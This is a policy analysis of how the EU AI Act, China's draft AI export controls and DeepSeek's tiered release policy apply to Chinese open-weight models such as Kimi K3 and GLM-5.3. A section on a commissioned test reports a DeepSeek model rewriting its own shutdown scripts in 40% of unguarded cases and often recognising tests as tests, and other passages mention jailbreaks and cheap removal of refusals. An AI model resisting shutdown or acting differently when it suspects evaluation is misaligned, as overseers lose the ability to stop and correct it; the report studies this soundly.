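Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Under Article 3, releasing a model for free still counts as placing it on the market if the company does so in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission counts both API access and a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, so either step was enough if people in the EU could use Kimi K3. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply, but Kimi K3 came too late for this transition period.

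Moonshot, not Hugging Face, is the provider. The guidelines give a nearly identical example, in which a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository is the provider.

Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify as open source under the Act, even though anyone can download it. Its licence requires larger companies that sell access to sign a separate agreement. The guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial terms for particular uses or add conditions once a product reaches a certain number of users. The MIT licence of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would pass this test.

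The licence matters little, however, if Kimi K3 poses systemic risk. The US rule's formula, 6*ND*, gives a rough estimate of its training compute if *N* counts only the parameters active at a time. If Moonshot used 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, Kimi K3 would cross the threshold with about 46 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.7%, active. In DeepSeek's V3 the share was 5.5%. At that share, training Kimi K3 would have taken about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.

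Moonshot could use Article 52(2) to contest the presumption by arguing that Kimi K3 was not among the most advanced models. Raschka's estimate that it was 95 days behind the leading closed models would support this argument. But Moonshot would have to prove its case, its duties would continue in the meantime, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model.

If the presumption holds, Moonshot should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they would normally learn this before the main training run. Moonshot should also have appointed a representative before 16 July and prepared all the documents in the table.

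The Act's continuing duties are hard to apply to open-weight models. Article 55 requires the provider to reduce risks and report serious incidents throughout the model's life, but Moonshot can't see what people do with their own copies. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code of Practice acknowledges this difficulty and emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users. The Code's commitment to secure the model's weights also stops applying once they are published, so most of the Act's protection against an open-weight model's risks has to come before release.

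### When a European firm hosts or changes the model

If a cloud company in Frankfurt hosts Kimi K3 unchanged, Moonshot remains the model's provider and the host takes on none of the duties in the table. A firm that builds a chatbot on the model becomes the provider of an AI system and must follow separate rules, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

A firm that fine-tunes the model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the changes took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K3, a third would be about 10^25 operations on the estimate above. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

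Reaching even this lower limit would cost about $7 million, assuming a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. Sea-Lion's extra training used less than 0.3% as much text as the original training, far short of a third, and very few of the derivatives on Hugging Face can come close.

Cursor's Composer 2 may be an exception. Cursor reported that it did three-quarters of the computing for the model itself, which is three times what Moonshot had used for the base model, Kimi K2.5. If the Commission counts computing in the same way, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 in the EU and would have to document only its own changes. But if Kimi K2.5 posed systemic risk, the law would presume that Composer 2 does too, and Cursor would also have to meet the duties in Article 55.

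The one-third test works poorly for safeguards. Vonk put the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, which buys far too little computing to make anyone a provider under the test. Yet removing refusals can change a model's risk much more than expensive training in Portuguese. The guidelines require a case-by-case assessment, so removing refusals could still count as a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. On that reading, someone who uploads a version of Kimi K3 that refuses nothing has no duties as its provider.

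A developer can also shift its duties to European firms. If Moonshot's licence for one of its models clearly excluded the EU, and a European firm built the model into a product anyway, the Commission would treat that firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document and evaluate a model whose training data it has never seen. Tencent excluded the EU from its licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model it published in November 2024.

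| What happens to Kimi K3 | Provider of the model in the EU | What the European firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hosts it unchanged | Moonshot | No model duties |
| Firm builds a chatbot on it | Moonshot | Duties for AI systems |
| Firm fine-tunes it lightly | Moonshot | No model duties |
| Firm retrains it past the one-third mark | The firm, for its version | Documentation of its changes and systemic-risk duties |
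| Moonshot excludes the EU, but a firm builds it into a product | The firm | All model duties, plus those for AI systems |

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on all these cases.

### What the AI Office can order, and what a recall would do

The AI Office prefers to start with talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If these fail, it can formally request information (Article 91) and evaluate the model (Article 92). It can download an open-weight model and run many of the tests itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it would still need the developer's help to learn how the model was trained.

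Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not separately for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it. Moonshot could carry out a withdrawal quite easily by deleting the files from Hugging Face and ending its own sales in the EU, but copies on other sites would remain.

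A recall would be much harder. Moonshot has separate agreements with the larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3, and might be able to use those agreements to make them stop. It has no such agreement with a firm that downloaded the weights for internal use, and it cannot disable that firm's copy. Changing the licence would have little effect on users who ignore licences. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it.

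Article 93 also covers only providers, so the AI Office can't use it to order the Frankfurt host to delete Kimi K3. National authorities supervise many of the products built on such models and could act against an unsafe product, but they would have to find out which model it contains. In practice, recalling an open-weight model would mean removing it from the largest European services while private copies kept running.

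### The position in late 2026

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that no major Chinese developer, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had signed the Code of Practice by January 2026. Most leading American developers had signed, though Meta had refused and xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign may comply with the Act in other ways, but the Commission warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reported in August that no Chinese model developers were among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The only Chinese company it found on the list was the computer maker Lenovo.

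There is little public evidence that Chinese companies have prepared documents for the EU. Technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request, so outsiders can't check it. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but many, not only Chinese ones, have published a thin one or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen3.8-Max's training data when it offered the weights.

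The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Some questions were about copyright, and the Commission specifically contacted developers that had not published a training summary. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about safety and security.

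The Commission didn't name the companies that received its requests, so Chinese companies may be among them, but none has been publicly identified. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can then be fined for not answering. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their models' break-ins, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). There is no known fine, restriction, withdrawal or recall under these rules against a Chinese developer or anyone else.

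The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urge the EU to use all its powers, including removing models from the market. The groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing. Verification would matter for a model like Kimi K3, whose legal status may depend on a compute figure that only Moonshot knows exactly.

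### Whether market access gives the EU leverage

Chinese companies want European customers. Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud division and is building Qwen into its software for managing products. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to a DeepSeek model. The American restriction on Claude Fable 5 in June also made European companies more wary of relying on American suppliers. A Chinese developer that wants these customers has a good reason to appoint a representative and publish its documents.

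Customers can press developers to comply even if the AI Office does nothing. A bank that builds on Qwen needs to understand the model to meet its own legal duties, and its lawyers may reject a supplier that provides no documentation. Compliance can also help people outside Europe. A developer usually publishes the same weights everywhere, so if it strengthens refusal training or removes dangerous training data to comply with EU rules, users in Brazil would benefit too. A company that hosts its model could instead offer the safer version only in Europe.

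The Act applies to a Chinese company that uploads a model people in the EU can download, provided this counts as commercial activity. But the EU has little leverage over a company with no European sales to block. It would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, because it would need China's help. DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator in 2025 that European law did not apply to it.

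The EU's dependence on these models also weakens its threat to remove them from the market. Removing Kimi K3 or Qwen would raise costs for European firms and push some of them back to American suppliers, while attackers would keep their copies. The Commission would probably hesitate to remove a model over a missing summary of training data, but it would hesitate much less after a serious attack.

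The AI Office therefore has the most leverage over Alibaba, which sells cloud services to large European businesses, and the least over a laboratory that only uploads files. It also has more leverage over closed models, because withdrawing a hosted model from the EU ends access to it there. Alibaba kept its best model, Qwen4-Max, closed, so the AI Office can regulate it more easily than any of the open-weight Qwen models.

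## China's draft export controls of October 2026

The EU can fine a Chinese developer or block its sales, but China's government is much better placed to stop it from publishing a model's weights. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of the largest and most capable language models. The draft exempts weights that are already public and promises automatic licences for new open releases. But developers of the most advanced models would apparently still need a licence, which Beijing could later decide to withhold.

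### From the summer talks to the draft

Officials had discussed limits for months. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks, led by the commerce ministry, to June. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters made the talks public on 7 July. The talks involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and concerned foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-weight models may also have been included, according to RANE's *China: Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

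Ten days later Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was that AI must be secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Some observers nonetheless thought his remarks on open source settled the matter.

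Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, seven weeks before the draft. In Anthropic's tests, the model completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for the closed Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year, before the model's release, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Lawyers who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that some AI entries kept changing as the industry advanced, so GLM-5.3 may have influenced the details.

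*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) traces the draft partly to a dispute unrelated to open weights, over the sale of Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China and moved to Singapore in mid-2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Several of the draft's provisions would apply directly to such a deal.

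The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. EconoTimes reported on 22 October that the ministries had not issued a final catalogue. It is unconfirmed whether they have issued one since the consultation closed, and the final terms may differ from the draft.

### What the draft covers

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones, as the commerce ministry explained in July 2025. They can export any other technology without a licence if they register the contract. The draft would add 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies. Of these 40, 23 concern AI, 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine.

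For language models, the category depends partly on the training data. Chinese law has special protections for "important data" and stricter ones for "core data", which bear most directly on national security. A model trained on core data would be prohibited, and one trained on important data would be restricted, however small it is.

The core technology of a large model would also be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions, as 荣 lists them:

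- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the parameter condition, the second one, even if its training took only about a third of 10^26 operations, as the rough estimate for the EU rules suggested. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 counts it among the global top ten. Most Qwen models are far too small to meet the parameter condition and too weak to rank in the top ten.

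The ranking condition matters most in the long run. Unlike the withdrawn American rule, which counted only training operations, China's draft would cover a very efficient model if it ranked high enough, and the threshold would rise as the leading models improved. But rankings vary by benchmark, so a company just outside the top ten on one could be in the top ten on another.

Two further entries concern hacking. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure and endanger humanity's common security if non-state actors or hostile groups obtained it. It isn't clear whether the first entry covers general-purpose models that can write attack code or only specialised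 tools. If it covers general-purpose models, China would have to prohibit exports of its best coding models, which would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's stated support for open source.

The AI agents restricted under the draft include those that can break a job into at least 20 steps, or coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with specified success rates. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The restricted list also includes designs for some advanced AI chips and 3D flash memory, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

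### Transferring a model and giving access to it

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer in Brazil who sends a request to a model in Hangzhou causes no export, because the weights stay in China, but giving a bank in São Paulo its own copy of the model moves the technology abroad.

| How a company supplies a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
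|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Copy on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| First publication of the weights | Apparently a licence, which would be automatic |
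| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for lightweight versions does not fit the test well, because putting a model on a phone in Brazil sends its weights abroad. The ministry presumably considers such models too weak to matter. The other exemptions are commercially convenient. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that products made with the listed technologies could generally still be exported freely.

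The American diffusion rule drew much the same line and used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but it sorted countries into friendly and unfriendly ones. 玉渊谭天 contrasts this with China's "non-discriminatory" technical standards. It somewhat overstates the difference, because the ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, Announcement No. 48 from the Chinese commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies before making them. The requirement will last until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that were already under way on 16 October. A company must register if it sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can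 add other cases. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

Registration is a weaker control than licensing. The announcement requires information about the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology's purpose and the expected price, but it mentions no approval or waiting period. These requirements suit a sale to a single buyer better than an open release, which has no particular recipient or destination and usually no price.

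### Whether new weights would need a licence

The ministry's exemption covers technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were all public before October, so their weights should qualify. 荣 reaches the same conclusion for Kimi K3 and V4-Pro. However, 荣 notes that Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, would not be exempt.

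Publishing a restricted model's weights for the first time appears to count as an export that needs a licence, which the ministry would normally grant at once. The ministry lists making AI technology open source among the exports that qualify for automatic licences and similar measures, and says companies could essentially export as soon as they file. If first releases were exempt, they wouldn't need a licence at all. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise describes models released in the past as outside the controls and future releases as eligible for automatic licences. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) mentions only the exemption for past releases, so readers of the English report could easily conclude that all open releases are free of controls.

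An automatic licence probably wouldn't allow a developer to export a prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, told 玉渊谭天 that companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies but cannot export prohibited ones. If the ministry decided that a new model contained malicious-code technology, or that its developer had trained it on core data, the open-source provision might not help the developer.

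The announcement and the ministry's answers don't cover cases where a company first publishes a model on ModelScope, a Chinese site. Anyone abroad could download the files within minutes, and the developer could then argue that the model was already in the public domain. If the ministry took its own rules seriously, it would treat the first upload as an export regardless of where the server was, but the final text would need to make this clear.

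玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, the first cases under the registration rule, had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, but it didn't name the models. As *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration didn't give the company its first access to foreign markets. The two cases suggest that the authorities want to be told about open releases and that they didn't delay these two companies.

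Liu Hongmei, a lawyer, expects that the rules will not disrupt companies' overseas plans. She and her colleague Liu Jing, also a lawyer, say that the draft reflects many of the companies' concerns and that companies now mainly want clearer operating instructions. Both helped with the consultation and were speaking to a state-affiliated account, so they had little reason to say much about how the ministry might use its powers later.

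### How far Beijing might go

Webster thinks the Chinese government has embraced open models and wants security just as much, but hasn't decided how to balance the two. Officials can stop a release, by law or otherwise, and they didn't stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Webster infers that they didn't consider these models an unacceptable risk.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds. Most people in China get online through services that check their identity and monitor what they write, the models have some political limits, and running the most capable ones takes very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026), made a similar prediction in July. Witzke said that as open-weight models approach the hacking and biological risks of Mythos, China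 may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

Both commented before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Beijing let Z.ai publish that model despite its hacking ability. Either officials set the limit higher than Witzke expected, or they lacked a suitable procedure, like the one the draft would create, for acting in the two weeks between the announcement and the release.

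Other commentators therefore see the draft as preparation for stopping releases later. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it isn't doing so. 玉渊谭天 approvingly describes a similar aim, which is to build a finely tuned national capability that includes the "targeted interception" of transfers that could endanger national security. It mainly has disguised commercial deals in mind, but the same licensing office would handle open releases. Once every developer of a leading model has to apply before publishing, the ministry could tighten the rules by taking open-source releases off the list of automatic licences. It wouldn't need to build a new system or search for the companies concerned.

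The case that weights will stay open rests on what China gains from them. Webster lists many of the benefits: Chinese models have spread into work around the world, some Qwen users go on to buy Alibaba's cloud services, and cheap open models undercut American companies' prices. 玉渊谭天 adds a safety argument. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so once the weights are public, researchers and governments everywhere can look for dangers and build safety tools. This argument is stronger for models with modest risks than for dangerous ones, since nobody can recall the weights after release.

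The draft does not restrict hosted access, which also weakens the commercial case for openness. AsiaOne notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad under it. Alibaba could sell access to Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, to customers worldwide through its API without a licence, but would apparently need one to publish the weights. If Beijing wanted only foreign customers, closed models would be enough. The shortage of chips is a stronger reason to let companies publish weights, and the American rule of November 2026 on remote access makes that shortage worse.

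Developers have kept releasing weights since the draft, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B. These releases fit both Webster's reading and the commercial one, but they give little evidence of how the ministry would treat a more dangerous model, because Moonshot had cut hacking data from its model and Alibaba's is small. The ministry's decision on an application to publish a model clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would be better evidence. Companies may never submit such an application, however, because they may hold the model back themselves, as DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 suggests.

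## DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published the conditions under which it will release or hold back a model's weights. The 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* describes an internal framework that the company adopted voluntarily. Under this framework, DeepSeek could offer a strong model through its website and API without releasing its weights.

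DeepSeek says it will generally keep publishing weights. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), its reasons include faster research, outside scrutiny of models, and defensive tools that users can adapt, so that nobody depends on a single closed system.

### Separate decisions for the service and the weights

DeepSeek now approves hosted release and open-weight release separately, so a model that passes for the API doesn't automatically pass for download, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company assesses each model in four risk areas:

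- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that in each area the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Tendency matters because a model that can deceive people may have little tendency to do so. Whether the safeguards are sufficient can differ between the API and the download, so for every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek runs the tests in all four areas with the service-level safeguards switched off.

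These tests are more realistic than tests of the hosted service, but they leave the model's trained refusals in place, so they cover only people who download the model and run it unchanged. Someone who removes the refusals would have a more dangerous model than the one DeepSeek tested, unless the company also tests a deliberately altered version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### What each tier requires

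DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available through an API. It assigns a separate tier for each risk area and ignores the model's overall ranking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment, including tests without service-level safeguards |
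| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Also a red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and ethics committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Ethics committee approval and a red-line analysis that documents a safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes its red-line categories from a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. DeepSeek may publish the weights of an L3 model only if the analysis finds that the risk left after all safeguards is below the red line by some margin, and DeepSeek records that margin internally.

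At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, according to 程. Removing dangerous biology from the training data would be one example. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, 凤凰网科技 reports.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to 第一财经. DeepSeek also separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases. This should make it harder for product managers to influence test results, although product staff still sit on the committee that approves releases.

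### Classifying an imaginary model

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model that trails the best open-weight model in biology, matches it in persuasion, equals the leading closed models in hacking, and is weak in the abilities relevant to loss of control. The policy sets no numerical limits, so the scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
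|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 50 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Persuasion | 65 | 65 | 80 | L2 |
| Hacking | 85 | 70 | 85 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 40 | 55 | L1 |

The new model's average score is 57.5, slightly below the best open-weight model's 58.75. A policy based on average scores would have put it in the lowest tier, even though it equals the best closed model at hacking.

DeepSeek's policy applies its strictest condition to the weights because of the model's hacking score. The company can't publish them unless its red-line analysis documents a safety margin for hacking. It also has to meet the L2 conditions for persuasion, but only has to do the standard assessment for biology and loss of control. In the meantime, it could sell access through the API if a separate assessment of the API found the filters good enough.

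DeepSeek could also try to remove some of the model's hacking ability. If its hacking score fell to 78, hacking would drop to L2, and below 70 it would drop to L1. The committee would still have to approve publication because the model is at L2 in persuasion.

### When a rival publishes a stronger model

If Z.ai publishes an open-weight model that scores 68 in persuasion, the boundary between L1 and L2 rises from 65 to 68, and DeepSeek's model, still at 65, drops to L1 in that area. DeepSeek then no longer needs a red-line analysis for persuasion, even though its model is as persuasive as before.

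The top boundary moves in the same way. If OpenAI starts selling a model that scores 90 in hacking, DeepSeek's model falls from L3 to L2. If Z.ai then publishes the weights of a model that scores 86, DeepSeek's model falls to L1. DeepSeek could then publish its model under its standard procedure, even though it had recently withheld the model as too close to the frontier.

This would probably take months rather than years, based on the lags that AISI and Epoch AI measured. L3 works mainly as a delay unless red lines stop other developers too. The US and EU clauses tied to published models loosen in the same way, but under DeepSeek's policy the developer applies the comparison to its own releases.

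DeepSeek can also raise the lower boundary itself, because each L2 model it publishes may become the strongest open-weight model and therefore the standard against which the next one is judged.

The policy partly protects against this. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. The red-line analysis at L2 also compares the model with a level of danger instead of with its competitors. At L1, however, DeepSeek doesn't have to do this analysis, so one reckless release by another company could remove the requirement for every weaker model that follows. DeepSeek could still refuse to publish an L1 model if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable.

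GLM-5.3 would be L2 under DeepSeek's policy because, when Z.ai published it, it was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models but behind the best closed ones. Z.ai would have needed a red-line analysis and committee approval, and would have had to consider releasing it in stages, which it did anyway. DeepSeek's rules could therefore have allowed the release that most worried Western testers.

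### The shutdown test

A week before the policy came out, Concordia AI published a test of V4 Pro 0813, an updated version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the test, but *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the company did not review or veto the findings and that the two had agreed the fee in advance. Concordia tested the model through an API, with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

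In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts, the programs meant to switch it off, in 40% of the relevant cases. Guardrails reduced this to 12%, but they apply only to the hosted service.

The 40% figure is a poor guide to how often the model would resist shutdown in an ordinary office. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests, which may have changed its behaviour, and advises caution in interpreting the results. The model could edit a file to keep running, but escaping human control would take far more, and it had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. In October, Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that another tester, Fangcun AI, had found safety gaps in a DeepSeek model.

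Concordia's other results show a weakness in the tiers. It judged V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek's own evaluators agreed, the model would be L1 in every area and could skip the red-line analysis. Yet jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

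A weaker model that helps almost anyone can do more harm than a stronger one that usually refuses. DeepSeek tests a model's tendencies and safeguards at L1, but the model's tier depends on its ability, so poor results in those tests would not trigger the stricter conditions. The company could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis whenever a model does badly in the tests without guardrails, whatever its tier.

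### How much the policy binds DeepSeek

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. A good argument for this is that developers train against well-known tests, and a score that looked alarming last year may be ordinary now. But judgement leaves much room for error when a tier depends on a close comparison. An evaluator who accepted the Japanese institute's first, faulty result for GLM-5.3 would have put one of the models best at hacking in tier L1.

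Comparisons with closed models can also overrate DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek counted refusals like those SaferAI got from Claude Opus 4.7 as failures, the closed models would look weaker than they are and DeepSeek's model would reach L3 too soon. That mistake would do much less harm than underrating the model.

Outsiders will have trouble checking for either kind of mistake. DeepSeek promises a model card with every release, with a summary of the test results, the main conclusions and the reasons for publishing, but it doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* therefore suggests that organisations under the EU AI Act may still have to run their own tests before using the weights for high-risk purposes.

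DeepSeek has a reasonable case for keeping some of its analysis secret, since a detailed account of how a model attacks a network could help attackers. Before publishing an L3 model, it could show the full analysis to an outside evaluator and let the evaluator announce whether it agrees. DeepSeek's contract with Concordia suggests that the company can accept an unflattering report.

DeepSeek can change or ignore the policy. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) doubts whether companies will keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with profit. The committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff, and the company doesn't need outside approval to publish an L3 model. China's draft export controls could eventually require approval from the commerce ministry. For now, the main penalty for breaking the policy would be embarrassment if the breach were discovered.

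Under the policy, DeepSeek can do little once it has released a model's weights. It says it will monitor public reports and research about its published models and accept reports of problems. According to 程, DeepSeek's licences and terms of use are also supposed to cover the four kinds of harm. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, whose standard text does not restrict harmful uses.

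Withholding a model as L3 also gives others a reason to steal it. DeepSeek promises to protect its systems against theft and unauthorised release of weights, which matters little for a company that publishes all its models. The tiers apply only to release, so they don't stop DeepSeek from training a more dangerous model. Anthropic, by contrast, moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, as 第一财经 notes.

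### What the other Chinese companies have said

Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba have each limited or delayed a release, for different reasons. In July 2026 Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A month later Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Moonshot instead reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October with a plan to publish the weights (AsiaOne, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). DeepSeek's policy also allows this approach, and would move a model to a lower tier if the ability really were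 gone. Alibaba kept only the largest Qwen4 model closed, which also limits what attackers can download. These three companies made decisions about particular models and could decide differently next time. DeepSeek has committed in advance to a procedure for all its future models, so outsiders can at least check whether its next model card includes the promised safety statement.

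## Which rules would still work if China stayed outside

A group of states that agrees on AI rules without China should expect Chinese developers to release more capable open weights, because DeepSeek can change its release policy at any time and China's commerce ministry may keep granting every licence. No international standard prevents this. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The declaration from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris endorsed open-source AI for the public without treating the most advanced models separately. It had 64 signatories, but neither the United States nor Britain signed.

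A Chinese open-weight release would weaken some rules in an agreement more than others. Checks that keep criminals off a hosted model become much less useful once criminals can download an equally good one. A rule that binds a cloud company in Virginia still works, because it covers Chinese models run on the company's servers as well as American ones.

### What the published proposals would do

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify governments, rather than companies, for meeting common standards of AI oversight. The approach comes from bodies that deal with aviation safety and money laundering. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

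China exports so much that this threat might persuade it to join. The scheme is a much weaker defence against published weights. Weights don't pass through customs, and a Brazilian exporter who designed a product with Kimi K3 can leave that out, just as Cursor didn't at first mention Composer 2's Chinese base. An attacker has no goods to export, so they would lose nothing under the scheme.

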